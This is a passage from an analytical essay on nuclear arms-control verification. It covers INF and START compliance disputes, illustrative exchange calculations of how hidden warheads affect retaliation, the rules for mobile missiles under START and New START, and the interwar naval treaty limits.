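Dodge and Schneider ask how the department could know that any excess was small when it could no longer inspect. But Schneider's evidence for a large excess is weak. He relies partly on repeated statements by the commander of Russia's missile forces that about 400 land-based missiles were on duty, roughly 100 more than Schneider thinks the declared force allowed. The commander could have been counting secret missiles, or he could have been speaking loosely when he gave a round number in public.

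Their question is still the best argument for strict compliance. A government can safely ignore a small violation only if it has good reason to believe that the violation is small. Breaking the inspection rules can do more harm than adding a few dozen warheads, because it removes the evidence for that belief.

### Hafemeister's net assessment

When the Senate approved START in 1992, it required the president to compare the military significance of Soviet violations of arms treaties with that of Soviet compliance. Hafemeister, a physicist who had worked for the majority on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, thought the resulting report failed to make this comparison. Its section on the INF Treaty had four pages on violations and a fifth of a page on compliance. Its net assessment of the treaty was a single sentence saying that the treaty had strengthened Western security.

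Hafemeister supplied the missing figures for the INF Treaty. The Soviet Union destroyed 825 launchers and 1,846 missiles able to carry 3,154 warheads, more than three times the 856 warheads that the United States removed. He compared these reductions with six procedural Soviet violations and one probable violation involving SS-23 missiles. The procedural violations included nearly 200 journeys on which Soviet crews carried missiles on their launchers, which the treaty forbade, although the Soviet Union had notified the United States of the journeys. They also included errors in the initial Soviet data and a refusal to let inspectors X-ray missiles leaving Votkinsk for ten days in March 1990. Soviet officials relented after the Americans changed their procedures.

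The comparison shows that the treaty was worth having despite the violations, but not that the United States should have ignored them. A government can keep a good treaty and still respond when the other side breaks it. His assessment also predates the 9M729. A few battalions of these cruise missiles would hardly have changed a balance based on 1,846 destroyed missiles. They still led to the end of the treaty, so a net military benefit does not guarantee that governments will keep a treaty.

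Hafemeister also describes an accusation that turned out to be wrong. In 1987 American agencies split three to three over whether the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit on underground nuclear tests in the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty. President Reagan broke the tie by charging a "likely" violation. The charge depended on a correction for geological differences between the American and Soviet test sites, and measurements in 1988 helped show that this correction was much too low. The first Bush administration withdrew the charge in 1990. Under a policy of punishing every marginal violation, the United States would have punished the Soviet Union without good evidence.

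### The harms that retaliation absorbs

Assured retaliation offsets the direct military effect of extra warheads aimed at the United States. It also offsets much of the danger of breakout, as long as submarines at sea can still do unacceptable damage. But it can't offset violations that weaken the ability to retaliate, so the Krasnoyarsk radar warranted a firm response even though it could do little alone.

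Assured retaliation is less reassuring for America's allies. The 9M729 can reach much of Europe from western Russia, but not the American mainland. American submarines can retaliate for an attack on the United States, but a president might not risk American cities by using them after an attack on Poland. Allies who doubt that the United States would retaliate for them may want their own nuclear weapons or may give in to Russian threats. In June 2019 NATO's defence ministers said they would consider more exercises, surveillance, missile defences and conventional forces if Russia kept the missile, but ruled out new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe.

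Assured retaliation also doesn't restore lost inspections or stop a violator from concluding that it can go further, but it does give governments time to deal with these problems. The United States could spend eleven years investigating the 9M729 missile, arguing with Moscow and consulting allies because its ability to retaliate was never in doubt.

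## How many hidden warheads would change the outcome

A hundred hidden warheads would make almost no difference against a large force with submarines at sea, but they could destroy most of a defender's ability to retaliate if its force were small and all its missiles were in silos. An exchange calculation, which counts the weapons that survive a first strike, shows the difference. The forces and probabilities here are illustrative, although the larger force resembles the American one.

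Suppose each warhead aimed at a silo destroys the missile inside with probability p. If the warheads succeed or fail independently, the missile survives n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.8, the missile has a 0.2 chance of surviving one warhead, a 0.04 chance of surviving two and a 0.008 chance of surviving three. Each extra warhead lowers the missile's chance of survival by only a fifth as much as the one before.

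### A large force with submarines at sea

The defender has 400 silos with one warhead each, and 720 warheads on submarines at sea, about as many as eight American submarines carry. The attacker cannot find the submarines. It aims two warheads at every silo, 800 in all, and 4 percent of the silo missiles survive, which is 16. The defender can retaliate with those 16 warheads and the 720 at sea, for a total of 736.

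Suppose the attacker has hidden another 100 warheads and aims a third warhead at each of 100 of the silos. On average, four of those 100 missiles would have survived two warheads and 0.8 would survive three, so the hidden warheads destroy about three more missiles. The defender can retaliate with 733 warheads instead of 736, a fall of about 0.4 per cent.

Milburn and Watman's 100 secret missiles could have carried at most 1,000 warheads. Even that many hidden warheads could destroy at most the last 16 silo missiles, which would reduce the retaliation by about 2 per cent. No number of hidden warheads could reduce it below the 720 warheads at sea.

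An attacker this size would probably not need the hidden warheads. After firing 800 warheads at the silos, it would still have 750 of the 1,550 allowed under New START. It could use these remaining warheads if a third round against the silos or an attack on ports and command posts were worthwhile.

The result depends little on p. If p is 0.5, the defender has 820 warheads left, and the hundred hidden warheads destroy 12 or 13 of them, or 1.5 per cent. The loss stays below 2 per cent whatever p is. With p at 0.8, it stays below 1 per cent even if a surprise attack catches half the submarines in port, leaving only 360 warheads at sea.

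The Pentagon reached a similar judgement about the real forces in 2010, even for the silos. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010) quotes Gates's letter, in which he wrote that extra Russian warheads would only marginally affect the survival of American silo missiles. The planned American force had up to 420 silo missiles, 240 submarine missiles and 60 bombers. According to Hafemeister, the committee had already used an exchange model in its 1992 report on START to compare the forces that would survive with and without violations. Analysts who ran such models during the Cold War generally found that a breakout did not greatly change the result.

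### A small force without submarines

Suppose instead that each side has 100 silo missiles with one warhead each, and no submarines. An attacker that keeps to the limit can aim one warhead at each silo, and 20 missiles survive. With another 100 hidden warheads, it can aim two at each silo, and four missiles survive, which reduces the defender's ability to retaliate by 80 per cent.

The hidden warheads destroy 16 missiles here and about three in the large-force case, because here they are second shots instead of third shots. That accounts for a factor of five in the difference. The remaining factor of about 37 comes from how small the defender's remaining force is.

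The number of hidden warheads that would change the outcome depends on how many surviving warheads the defender needs to inflict unacceptable damage. If it needs ten, an attacker facing 100 silos would need 63 hidden warheads to reduce the average number of survivors to ten. If each side had 200 silo missiles, the attacker would need 188 hidden warheads, and if each had 400, it would need 588. The number of hidden warheads required therefore grows faster than the arsenals, from 63 per cent of the legal force to 147 per cent. The Republican senators who said in 2010 that cheating gives a greater advantage as arsenals shrink were right about forces like these.

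Ten is an arbitrary threshold, though. Four warheads could destroy four cities, and it is hard to think of a political aim for which a leader would accept that loss. Even if the attacker aimed two warheads at every silo, there would be a 98 per cent chance that at least one missile survived. A small force might therefore still deter a cheater, as long as the surviving missiles could reach their targets.

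### Adding a missile defence

A missile defence can take away that last protection. Suppose the attacker has one that can stop ten warheads. If the attacker has not cheated, 20 of the defender's missiles survive the first strike and about ten get through, but if it has cheated, only four survive and the defence stops them all. Cheating therefore cuts the defender's chance of landing at least one warhead from more than 99 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

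The small force would keep some ability to retaliate if it faced only the hidden warheads or only the defence, but almost none if it faced both. The same defence makes little difference to the large force, which gets 726 warheads through without cheating and 723 with it.

| Defender's force | Warheads that can retaliate if the attacker complies | If it hides 100 warheads | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
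| 400 silos, 720 warheads at sea | 736 | 733 | 0.4% |
| The same, against a defence that stops 10 | 726 | 723 | 0.4% |
| The same, no defence, but all submarines found and sunk | 16 | 13 | 20% |
| 100 silos | 20 | 4 | 80% |
| 100 silos, against a defence that stops 10 | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 silos, 90 warheads on one submarine at sea | 90 | 90 | 0% |

A defence of this size is realistic. In 2010 the United States had 30 interceptors in service against long-range missiles, enough to engage ten incoming warheads if it fired three at each. American officials described the system as protection against countries such as North Korea and Iran. Gates told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that trying to make Russia's nuclear force useless would be "enormously destabilizing" and unbelievably expensive. Thirty interceptors posed no such threat to a Russian force of 1,550 warheads, but they would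 have seriously threatened a force of 100, especially if Russia suspected that the United States had hidden some of its own warheads. Very deep cuts would therefore make small violations hard to tolerate unless the treaty also limited missile defences.

### Where the defender keeps its weapons

A small force can be less fragile than this. Suppose the defender puts 90 of its 100 warheads on one submarine at sea and the other ten in ten silos. The attacker can already fire ten legal warheads at each silo, so the 90 warheads at sea survive with or without the hidden hundred. Britain relies on a similar arrangement, with one of its four missile submarines always on patrol and no nuclear missiles on land.

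The weakness is that the defender then depends on one submarine. If the attacker finds it, the defender goes from 90 warheads to almost none. Even in the large-force case, the defender loses 90 warheads with each submarine, 28 times as many as the hundred hidden warheads destroy. If the attacker found and sank all eight submarines, only 16 silo missiles would survive, and the hidden warheads would reduce those by 20 per cent. A secret advance in tracking submarines, perhaps with the help of AI, would therefore be more dangerous than hidden warheads.

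In 1983 the Reagan administration in effect accepted this reasoning after a decade of alarm about a "window of vulnerability", the fear that Soviet missiles could destroy most American silos. *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* (Leitenberg, 1985) recounts that the administration decided it had to live with vulnerable silos. A presidential commission agreed that one vulnerable part of the force did not really matter as long as others were invulnerable.

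The calculation is different for mobile missiles. An attacker that does not know where the launchers are can only barrage the whole area where they might be. Suppose each warhead destroys every launcher within four kilometres, an area of about 50 square kilometres. If the launchers roam over 10,000 square kilometres, 100 warheads can cover half of that area, and another 100 hidden warheads can cover the rest, which would be disastrous for the defender. If the launchers roam over 100,000 square kilometres, the hidden warheads raise the coverage only from 5 to 10 per cent.

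Smaller arsenals can therefore make mobile missiles safer, because the attacker has fewer warheads for a barrage. A speaker quoted in a meeting summary, *The Future of Russian-US Strategic Arms Reductions*, thought that Russia's mobile missiles might become survivable if force levels fell far enough and the launchers dispersed properly. That is a good argument for deep cuts, but only if the other side actually makes them, because hidden warheads would restore its ability to barrage.

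The number of warheads on each missile matters too. If the 400 silo missiles in the large-force case carried three warheads each instead of one, the hundred hidden warheads would destroy about ten warheads, or 1.3 per cent of the total, instead of three. That loss is still small, but it is relevant to how the United States expands its forces now that New START is gone. Amato (2026), in *Why US strategic nuclear forces must expand after New START*, wants a force able to deliver roughly 2,400 deployed warheads in the near term. Russian cheating would matter even less if the extra warheads went on submarines at sea, whereas putting them in silos would mostly give Russia better targets.

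How useful a hidden warhead is also depends on how many legal ones the cheater can already aim at each target. According to Leitenberg, the Soviet Union had enough accurate land-based warheads in 1985 to aim two at every American silo, but the United States had too few to do the same to the more numerous Soviet silos. A secret American stockpile of accurate missiles would have made up the shortfall, while a Soviet stockpile of the same size would mostly have added a third warhead for each silo. The Soviet Union also kept a larger share of its warheads in silos, so it had more to fear from American cheating than the United States had from Soviet cheating.

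### Hiding weapons for protection

A state may also hide missiles to protect them. In the small-force case, a defender that conceals 20 extra missiles doubles the number that survive an attack, from 20 to 40, because the attacker does not know to aim at them. With a large force at sea, 20 extra missiles would add less than 3 per cent to the number that survive. When forces are small, cheating is therefore more tempting as a means of defence, as well as more dangerous.

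Henry Kissinger later estimated that the Soviet Union had 60 to 70 truly strategic weapons during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, against about 2,000 American ones. If Moscow had hidden another 20, they would have added much more to its ability to retaliate than to its ability to strike first. But if American intelligence had found them, it could not have been sure of this, because the same missile can serve either purpose. At low numbers, neither side could safely assume that the other's hidden missiles were only for retaliation.

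### What the arithmetic leaves out

Leitenberg collected more than 40 studies of this kind and found that analysts disagreed enormously about how well an attack on missile silos would work. He thought most published estimates greatly exaggerated American losses because they ignored major uncertainties.

One of them is the value of p, which combines the chance that a missile works at all with the chance that its warhead lands close enough. According to Leitenberg, a warhead of moderate accuracy and power may be effective against a silo built to withstand 300 pounds per square inch, but would probably fail against one built for 2,000. No country has tested a massive simultaneous launch.

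Extra shots may also be less useful than the formula implies. The explosion of one warhead can destroy or deflect the next, an effect known as fratricide. The defender might also launch its silo missiles before the attack arrived, so the attacker would hit empty silos. Both possibilities reduce the value of hidden warheads, though a state that depends on launching early risks starting a nuclear war by mistake.

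The most doubtful assumption is that warheads fail independently. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a shared fault, such as an error in the guidance software, makes every attacking warhead miss. For p to remain 0.8 on average, each warhead must succeed about 89 per cent of the time when there is no such fault. Firing one warhead at each of 100 silos still leaves 20 missiles on average. Adding the 100 hidden warheads reduces that average to 11, rather than the four expected if failures were independent, because a second warhead with the same fault also misses. The attacker also has a one in ten chance of facing all 100 missiles, which would worry a cautious leader much more than the average.

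The defender's weapons can have shared faults too. If all its submarines carry the same type of missile, as American ones do, the large force in the example could lose up to 720 warheads to a serious defect in that missile, far more than it would lose to any plausible amount of cheating. This is a reason to keep silo missiles and bombers even if submarines at sea are almost impossible to find.

Surviving missiles are also useless if nobody can order their launch. Leitenberg notes that an attack on command systems could be much smaller than one on the missiles and still leave a country unable to strike back at the attacker's remaining weapons. Retaliating against cities takes less coordination, but the order must still reach the crews. In the large-force case, the attacker has plenty of legal warheads to attack command systems. In the small-force case, it has used all its legal warheads on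 silos, so 20 hidden warheads aimed at command posts might do more to prevent retaliation than 100 aimed at missiles.

The calculation also doesn't cover what the two leaders would do afterwards. Nitze argued that the Soviet Union could destroy most American silo missiles with a small part of its force and hold the rest in reserve. The United States would then be afraid to retaliate, because the Soviet reserve could destroy its cities, and that prospect alone would let Moscow win concessions in a crisis. On this view, a hidden warhead may be most useful if the cheater never fires it. In the small-force case, an attacker could fire its 100 legal warheads and keep 100 hidden ones to threaten a defender that has only 20 left.

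Richard Garwin, McGeorge Bundy and other critics replied that no Soviet leader could count on an American president holding back after a nuclear attack. They are more convincing than Nitze when the defender has 736 warheads left, because the attacker would be risking its whole society on the defender's restraint. If one side has 20 left and the other has 100, Nitze's fear is more reasonable, although attacking would still be reckless.

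### Verification at low numbers

As arsenals shrink, monitors have to find smaller violations. *Verification Challenges at Low Numbers* predicts that verification will become significantly more demanding as arsenals fall from about 1,000 warheads to hundreds, and again as they fall to tens. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2011), an American government laboratory, thought a limit of 1,000 weapons might be straightforward to verify with New START's methods. At a few hundred, inspectors would have to count the weapons themselves instead of missiles and bombers, and more countries would have to take part. The number of countries also affects the exchange calculation, because two rivals that each hid 50 warheads could together do as much harm as one that hid 100, if they coordinated an attack.

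The counting would be hard because existing stockpiles are so large. Suppose Russia had about 3,700 warheads, as the American military does, and agreed to dismantle all but 100. The 63 hidden warheads that could change the outcome in the small-force case would be only 1.7 per cent of the original total. Monitors would have to account for almost every warhead Russia had ever had, including any it claimed to have dismantled years before.

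Past treaties provide little experience with this because they did not limit stored warheads. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) notes that shorter-range nuclear weapons, which are highly mobile and hard to define and track, have also remained outside formal verification. These gaps were tolerable at New START's levels because each side had so many survivable weapons. If each side were limited to 100 warheads, a country could use either gap to hide a force larger than the treaty allowed, provided it also had the missiles or aircraft to deliver it.

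In *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, Ifft (2014) argues that deep cuts would almost certainly require states to declare how many warheads they produce, store and dismantle. Inspectors would then have to confirm that an object presented as a warhead was one, without learning how to build it. Under START and New START, they usually had to confirm instead that an object was not nuclear.

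Researchers have developed two main methods for confirming that an object is a real warhead. One checks for attributes that all of a country's warheads share, such as a minimum mass of plutonium of the right grade. The other compares the object's radiation with a template from a genuine warhead of the same type. In both cases, a device called an information barrier would hide the measurements and show inspectors only a green or red light. These methods could stop a state from handing over fake warheads and keeping the real ones, but they would not find warheads that the state had never declared.

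For those, Ifft favours challenge inspections, in which inspectors can demand access to a suspicious site. States have rarely used them, and even very intrusive inspections may not settle suspicions. Inspectors in Iraq had unlimited access, yet it took a long time to convince people that the country had no Scud missiles left, and a Scud is much larger than a warhead.

If every country gave up its nuclear weapons, the threat of nuclear retaliation could no longer make a small violation harmless, because no other country would have the weapons to retaliate. The Stimson Center (2010) accepts that no state could be absolutely certain at the outset that all the others had disarmed. It would consider verification adequate if the measures available to prevent, remedy and punish cheating made the remaining doubts tolerable. Much would then depend on how well other governments responded to a violation,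 which Ifft considers probably the weakest part of existing verification systems.

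## Mobile missiles and the fear of hidden stockpiles under START

START allowed each side 6,000 warheads, far more than it needed for retaliation, but senators still worried about Soviet missiles that American intelligence could not count, especially mobile ones. Mobility makes deterrence more stable by protecting missiles from attack, but it also lets a country hide them from its treaty partner.

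The SALT negotiators had largely avoided the problem of hidden stockpiles by counting silos. Mobile missiles travelled in canisters that replaced much of a launch site's equipment, so a spare missile in a warehouse needed little more than a truck to be launched. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, concluded in *Verification Technologies* (1990) that a treaty would have to account for stored mobile missiles as well as deployed ones.

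START had to let the United States count its rival's mobile missiles without letting it aim at them. Thielmann (2010), in *New START Verification*, a paper for the Arms Control Association, points out that a state able to track such missiles in real time could also destroy them. The treaty therefore could not rely on following every missile.

### What a secret mobile force would need

The Soviet Union began deploying two mobile intercontinental missiles in the 1980s. The SS-25, which had been part of the dispute over SALT II, carried one warhead and travelled by road. The SS-24 carried ten and travelled by rail. By the start of 1990 the Soviet Union had about 240 of these mobile missiles.

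A country building a secret missile force needs factories to make rocket motors and assemble missiles, and a launcher for every missile it wants to fire early in a war. It then has to store everything out of sight, maintain it, train crews and occasionally test-fire a missile to check that the others still work. OTA thought satellites and inspectors could find traces of hidden missiles at each of these stages. Concealing the whole system indefinitely would be difficult, though not necessarily impossible.

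Some experts doubted that Soviet commanders would trust missiles from a secret factory if none had been flight-tested. Others thought that firing the motors on a ground stand would be enough. According to OTA, each group believed that its position was the consensus.

A cheater could avoid some of these difficulties by using the bases and crews that the treaty allowed. OTA described two ways to do this:

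- The Soviet Union could store extra missiles and launchers, then leave the treaty openly and add them to the legal force. This would be quickest with the SS-24, because crews could hitch extra launcher cars to existing trains.
- Illegal road launchers could take turns with legal ones at the same base, so that observers never saw too many at once. Analysts called this "hot bunking".

Such suspicions had a precedent. In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the Soviet Union might have secretly deployed an earlier mobile missile, the SS-16. The Heritage Foundation notes that American satellites and other sensors could not determine whether it had.

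### START's rules for mobile missiles

START allowed each side 1,100 warheads on deployed mobile missiles, enough for 110 SS-24s or 1,100 SS-25s. This required no cuts, because neither side was above the limit when the treaty was signed, according to the US government commentary reproduced in FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*.

The limits on spares did more to prevent breakout. Article IV of the State Department's *START Treaty* allowed each side 250 non-deployed mobile missiles, at most 125 of them for rail launchers, and 110 non-deployed mobile launchers, at most 18 of them for rail. If the Soviet Union had loaded every spare launcher it was allowed, it would have gained 180 warheads on trains and 92 on trucks, less than 5 per cent of its total warhead limit. It could have fired the remaining 140 spare missiles only by reloading launchers that had already fired.

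The treaty slowed reloading by banning equipment and exercises for rapid reload, allowing only two spare missiles of each type at a mobile base, and requiring storage sites to be at least 100 kilometres from where mobile missiles operated.

Other rules limited where deployed missiles could go. Thomson (1992), in *The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty and Its Verification*, a guide from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, explains that road-mobile missiles had to be based in "restricted areas" of no more than five square kilometres, with at most ten launchers in each. Deployment areas of up to 125,000 square kilometres surrounded these restricted areas. Normally, no more than 15 per cent of road-mobile missiles could be outside their restricted areas at once. Similar rules applied to rail-mobile missiles, with garrisons in place of restricted areas.

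These rules made the missiles easier to count in peacetime, but also easier to destroy. The earlier exchange calculation assumed that each warhead destroys launchers across 50 square kilometres. One such warhead could destroy all ten launchers in a restricted area, while covering a full deployment area would take 2,500.

The treaty therefore let either side disperse its whole force in a crisis if it thought its missiles were in danger. That side had to notify the other, but both could then suspend inspections and most notifications until the dispersal ended, so protecting the missiles took priority over counting them.

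To keep the count reliable the rest of the time, START used several overlapping checks:

- Every mobile missile had a serial number in a shared database, which inspectors could compare with the missiles they found at a base.
- Each side gave at least 24 hours' notice before moving a deployed missile to another site, and reported its arrival within 48 hours.
- Up to seven times a year, each side could ask the other to display missiles or bombers at a chosen base. For road-mobile missiles, this meant opening the shelter roofs so that satellites could look inside.
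- After a dispersal exercise, inspectors could check that the launchers returning to a base were the ones that belonged there.

The most ambitious check was at the factories. American monitors could stay permanently outside the gates of the plants at Votkinsk in Russia, which assembled the SS-25, and Pavlograd in Ukraine, which assembled the SS-24, and count every mobile missile that came out. Satellites had provided only estimates, because they could not watch a plant all the time or always tell one large vehicle from another.

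The Soviet Union wanted an American plant to monitor in return, but the United States had no mobile intercontinental missiles. According to the Congressional Research Service, Washington solved this by classifying its Peacekeeper missile as mobile, although it had deployed Peacekeepers only in silos. Soviet monitors could then watch a factory in Utah that made the missile's first stage.

Together these rules made it risky to mix hidden missiles with legal ones. The Congressional Research Service concedes that the rules would not have stopped a determined government from building some extra missiles and hiding them elsewhere. But those missiles would have needed their own bases and support, which satellites might find.

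### The rocket-motor plants

The factory checks had a large gap because monitors at Votkinsk could count only the missiles that passed through its gates. A secret plant with a supply of motors could assemble missiles that they would not count. American negotiators had therefore wanted permanent monitors at the plants that made solid-fuel rocket motors, and an account of every motor produced.

The Soviet Union resisted, and the United States gave up the demand in return for concessions on its B-1 and B-2 bombers, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance With the START Treaty* (1992). The committee did not say what the concessions were. START's bomber rules were valuable to the United States because they counted a bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles as one warhead, however many bombs it carried.

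Linton Brooks, the chief American negotiator, admitted to the committee that the final treaty gave "less confidence" that the Soviet Union was not making or storing extra missiles at undeclared sites. START restricted first-stage motors for mobile missiles to listed locations, but nobody counted them as they left the factory. Inspectors could visit a suspected assembly site only if it was on an agreed list of three sites for each side.

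Bombers that could take off on warning improved the United States' ability to retaliate, and the administration chose to protect its freedom to use them even though this meant knowing less about Soviet missiles. The committee declined to judge whether the exchange was worthwhile. The exchange makes most sense if a few hidden missiles would do little harm.

### Why the Soviet Union might have cheated

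OTA considered five reasons for cheating on START's limits on land-based missiles and found an objection to each.

| Possible Soviet aim | OTA's objection |
|---|---|
| Disarm the United States completely | Unlikely against the American mix of submarines, bombers and land-based missiles |
| Destroy American land-based missiles | Soviet forces could already destroy most fixed ones, and mobile ones would be extremely difficult to hit |
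| Cover more protected targets that have to be hit quickly | The Soviet Union already had many warheads for each such target |
| Keep a hidden reserve safe from attack | Legal mobile missiles should already be safe enough |
| Prepare to leave the treaty with an advantage | Stockpiling missiles legally would be cheaper and easier |

Only the first objection is directly about assured retaliation. The second and third are about diminishing returns, because the Soviet Union could already do most of what the extra missiles would allow. The last two are about legal ways it had to get the same benefit. START put no overall limit on stored missiles for silos or submarines, so a government could build a reserve without breaking the treaty.

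These objections assume that Soviet leaders would have reasoned as OTA did. The study did not estimate how likely they were to cheat. It still recommended monitoring the limits, on the grounds that "cheating, however uninviting, should not be free." People also disagreed about what was militarily significant, and a later treaty with much lower limits might inherit START's inspection rules.

OTA also saw "no objective or quantifiable answer" to the question of how much verification was enough. More inspections would improve confidence, but the United States would have to accept the same inspections at its own factories and bases. Preparing a few dozen American sites might cost a few hundred million dollars, while preparing many hundreds could cost tens of billions. Soviet inspectors might also learn military and commercial secrets, and some searches of private property could raise constitutional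 problems.

That is a reasonable way to decide how many inspectors to pay for, but the standard of effective verification also requires a rough estimate of how large a violation would have to be to matter militarily. Without one, officials cannot know whether they would detect such a violation in time. OTA left that estimate to others, and two years later the Senate Intelligence Committee tried to get one from the Pentagon.

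### The Senate Intelligence Committee's findings in 1992

The committee reviewed several hundred documents, held two closed hearings and produced a classified report of more than 160 pages. In its public summary, which it approved unanimously in September 1992, the committee agreed with the intelligence agencies that they could monitor most of the treaty well. The agencies could count deployed silo missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers with "virtual certainty", and believed they could count deployed mobile missiles adequately.

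The committee called the agencies' overall ability to monitor non-deployed mobile missiles "questionable". It was particularly worried that the Soviet Union or its successors might secretly build both missiles and launchers. Such missiles could enlarge the force or reload launchers that had already fired.

Robert Gates, the director of central intelligence at the time, told the Senate that his agencies could "neither confirm nor refute" the Soviet figures for non-deployed missiles, and that some undeclared missiles might be stored at unknown sites. But he judged that the Soviet Union had not run "a large-scale program to store several hundred or more" of them. Gates later defended New START as defence secretary.

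This was an upper limit on missiles, and the number of warheads would have depended on the type of missile. A hidden stock of 100 missiles, which Gates's judgement did not rule out, would have carried 100 warheads if they were all SS-25s and 1,000 if they were all SS-24s. In the earlier exchange calculation, even 1,000 hidden warheads reduced the large force's ability to retaliate by only about 2 per cent. Without extra launchers, the missiles would also have been useless in the opening attack.

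The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, thought the agencies' cheating scenarios had minimal military significance. But they would not say how many secretly deployed missiles would be significant, answering instead that "there is little military incentive for them to resort to cheating".

The committee wanted to know how much harm a given number of missiles would do. The chiefs did not answer that question and instead replied that Moscow had no good reason to build them. The committee warned that countries sometimes break treaties for reasons that have little to do with rational military planning as Americans understand it.

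It would have preferred the chiefs to specify which types and levels of cheating would matter, ideally before the intelligence agencies published their scenarios. If military planners choose a threshold after learning what the agencies might miss, they can set it just above that level and declare the treaty verifiable. Gates had roughly estimated how much the Soviet Union could have hidden, but without a figure from the chiefs, nobody could compare his estimate with the amount that would matter.

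The committee's public report gives no reason for the chiefs' refusal to name a number. They may have had no useful number to give, because with submarines safe at sea, any honest threshold might have looked absurdly high. They may also have worried that a public figure would give critics something to attack and show Moscow what Washington would tolerate.

The committee wrote that the "dramatically, and perhaps permanently, decreased threat" from the Soviet Union's successors was critical to its confidence in American monitoring. It said the same gaps would have caused "much more concern" if the Soviet Union had still been united, aggressive and militarily effective.

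The Soviet collapse had made cheating both harder and less likely. Pavlograd was now in independent Ukraine, so Russia could no longer obtain new SS-24s from there without another government's cooperation. Russia was also short of money and had a freer press. The committee expected most problems under the treaty to come from poverty and quarrels among the new states rather than from secret weapons programmes.

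The committee did not trust Moscow completely, however. Russia had inherited a secret biological weapons programme that might still have been running. The committee saw this as a sign that the Russian military might also be able to begin or continue violating START, possibly against the wishes of civilian leaders.

### What New START kept and dropped

New START dropped most of the special rules for mobile missiles. It had no separate limit on their warheads, no cap on non-deployed mobile missiles, and no restricted areas of five square kilometres. It also ended permanent monitoring at Votkinsk, notifications of dispersal exercises, and the inspections that followed those exercises. Mobile launchers still counted towards the treaty's overall launcher limit.

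New START kept the serial numbers and extended them to all the missiles and bombers it covered. Inspectors could still read them at bases, and Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new missile left the factory so that American satellites could watch for it.

Keeping monitors at Votkinsk had become harder to justify politically, because the United States no longer made a missile that Russian monitors could count and Russia resented being the only country with foreigners at its factory gate. Thielmann recounts that the Bush administration agreed in October 2008 to close the site when START expired, as part of a broader proposal that failed. The monitors left in December 2009, before New START was signed.

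Supporters argued that the United States needed the monitors less by then. American inspectors had 15 years of experience with Russian missiles, and any missiles the Soviet Union had hidden before START would be old and probably poorly maintained. The Congressional Research Service reported that Russia was adding only six or seven missiles a year, compared with dozens in the 1980s. At that rate, a secret force of 100 missiles would equal about 15 years of openly reported additions.

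Satellites had improved too. Thielmann notes that France's commercial SPOT satellites could show details 25 metres across in 1988 and 2.5 metres across in 2010, and he assumes that secret American satellites had also become much better.

The Heritage Foundation drew the opposite conclusion from the same 15 years. It cited a 2005 State Department report that Russia had kept SS-25 launchers outside their restricted areas for long periods, and had moved some new launchers to a site more than 60 miles from their factory without declaring them. Russia eventually allowed inspections where it had kept the SS-25s. Heritage argued that the episode proved Russia could operate mobile missiles for long periods from sites that looked nothing like normal bases, and that without restricted areas such missiles could be almost anywhere in Russia.

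This is a good argument for keeping restricted areas, because a launcher outside one was itself evidence of a violation. It is a weaker argument for keeping the monitors at Votkinsk, who counted missiles. The undeclared vehicles were launchers from a different kind of factory, so the United States must have learned about them in some other way.

The low production rate does not fully answer the critics either, because it covers only the missiles that Russia added to its known force. The gate monitors were there to make sure the factory was not producing others. Some critics also pointed out that Russia itself supplied the serial numbers, so the United States could not be certain that each one was unique. New START's supporters were relying both on Russia having little reason to cheat and on the United States being able to catch it.

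### Retaliation and politics in the Senate's decision

Assured retaliation explains much of why the executive branch accepted START's gaps. The Joint Chiefs thought the cheating scenarios would give Moscow little military benefit given American capabilities, and that judgement did not depend on a friendly government in Moscow. OTA had made a similar case in 1990, and the administration dropped its demand to monitor the motor plants and signed the treaty months before the Soviet Union dissolved.

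Assured retaliation explains less about the Senate. If submarines at sea made a few hundred hidden missiles harmless, they would have done so no matter who governed in Moscow. Yet the Intelligence Committee wrote that it would have worried much more about a stronger and more hostile Soviet Union. Senators must have doubted the chiefs' judgement, or thought that hidden missiles could cause political harm that retaliation would not prevent.

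American submarines had been just as hard to find in 1984, when the Reagan administration reported its suspicions about the SS-16. Assured retaliation therefore cannot explain the more relaxed attitude of 1992. Between those years, the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev accepted inspections that had been almost unimaginable a few years earlier, and then it collapsed.

Besides changing the politics, the Soviet collapse made a large secret programme harder to build and conceal, which is one of the premises of Harold Brown's double bind. But the administration's confidence depended heavily on its view that Russia was neither able nor inclined to cheat. The Joint Chiefs could tolerate possible hidden missiles because the United States could still retaliate, while the Senate could tolerate them because the Cold War had ended. The record of 1992 cannot show whether senators would have approved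 the same treaty with only one of those reassurances.

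## Naval limits between the world wars, when no side had assured retaliation

Between 1922 and 1936 the main naval powers limited their fleets by treaty, although none could count on being able to retaliate after a defeat. A country that lost its battleships needed years to replace them, and meanwhile the winner could blockade its ports and take its colonies. Every admiralty therefore watched its strength relative to its rivals, and a small secret addition to a rival's fleet could in principle do much more harm than a few extra nuclear warheads did later.

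### The limits

The Washington treaty of 1922 stopped a building race that the United States, Britain and Japan did not want to pay for. Its text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), limits capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and aircraft carriers. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions the signatories could not start building new ones for ten years. According to Arms Control Wonk (2012), the United States gave up 771,000 tons of capital ships, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000.

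Other warships could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches, but the treaty did not limit their number, so the navies began competing to build cruisers. The London treaty of 1930 (text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*) closed this gap for the three largest navies.

| Total tonnage | United States | British Empire | Japan | Japan as a share of the US |
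|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (1922) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% |
| Aircraft carriers (1922) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
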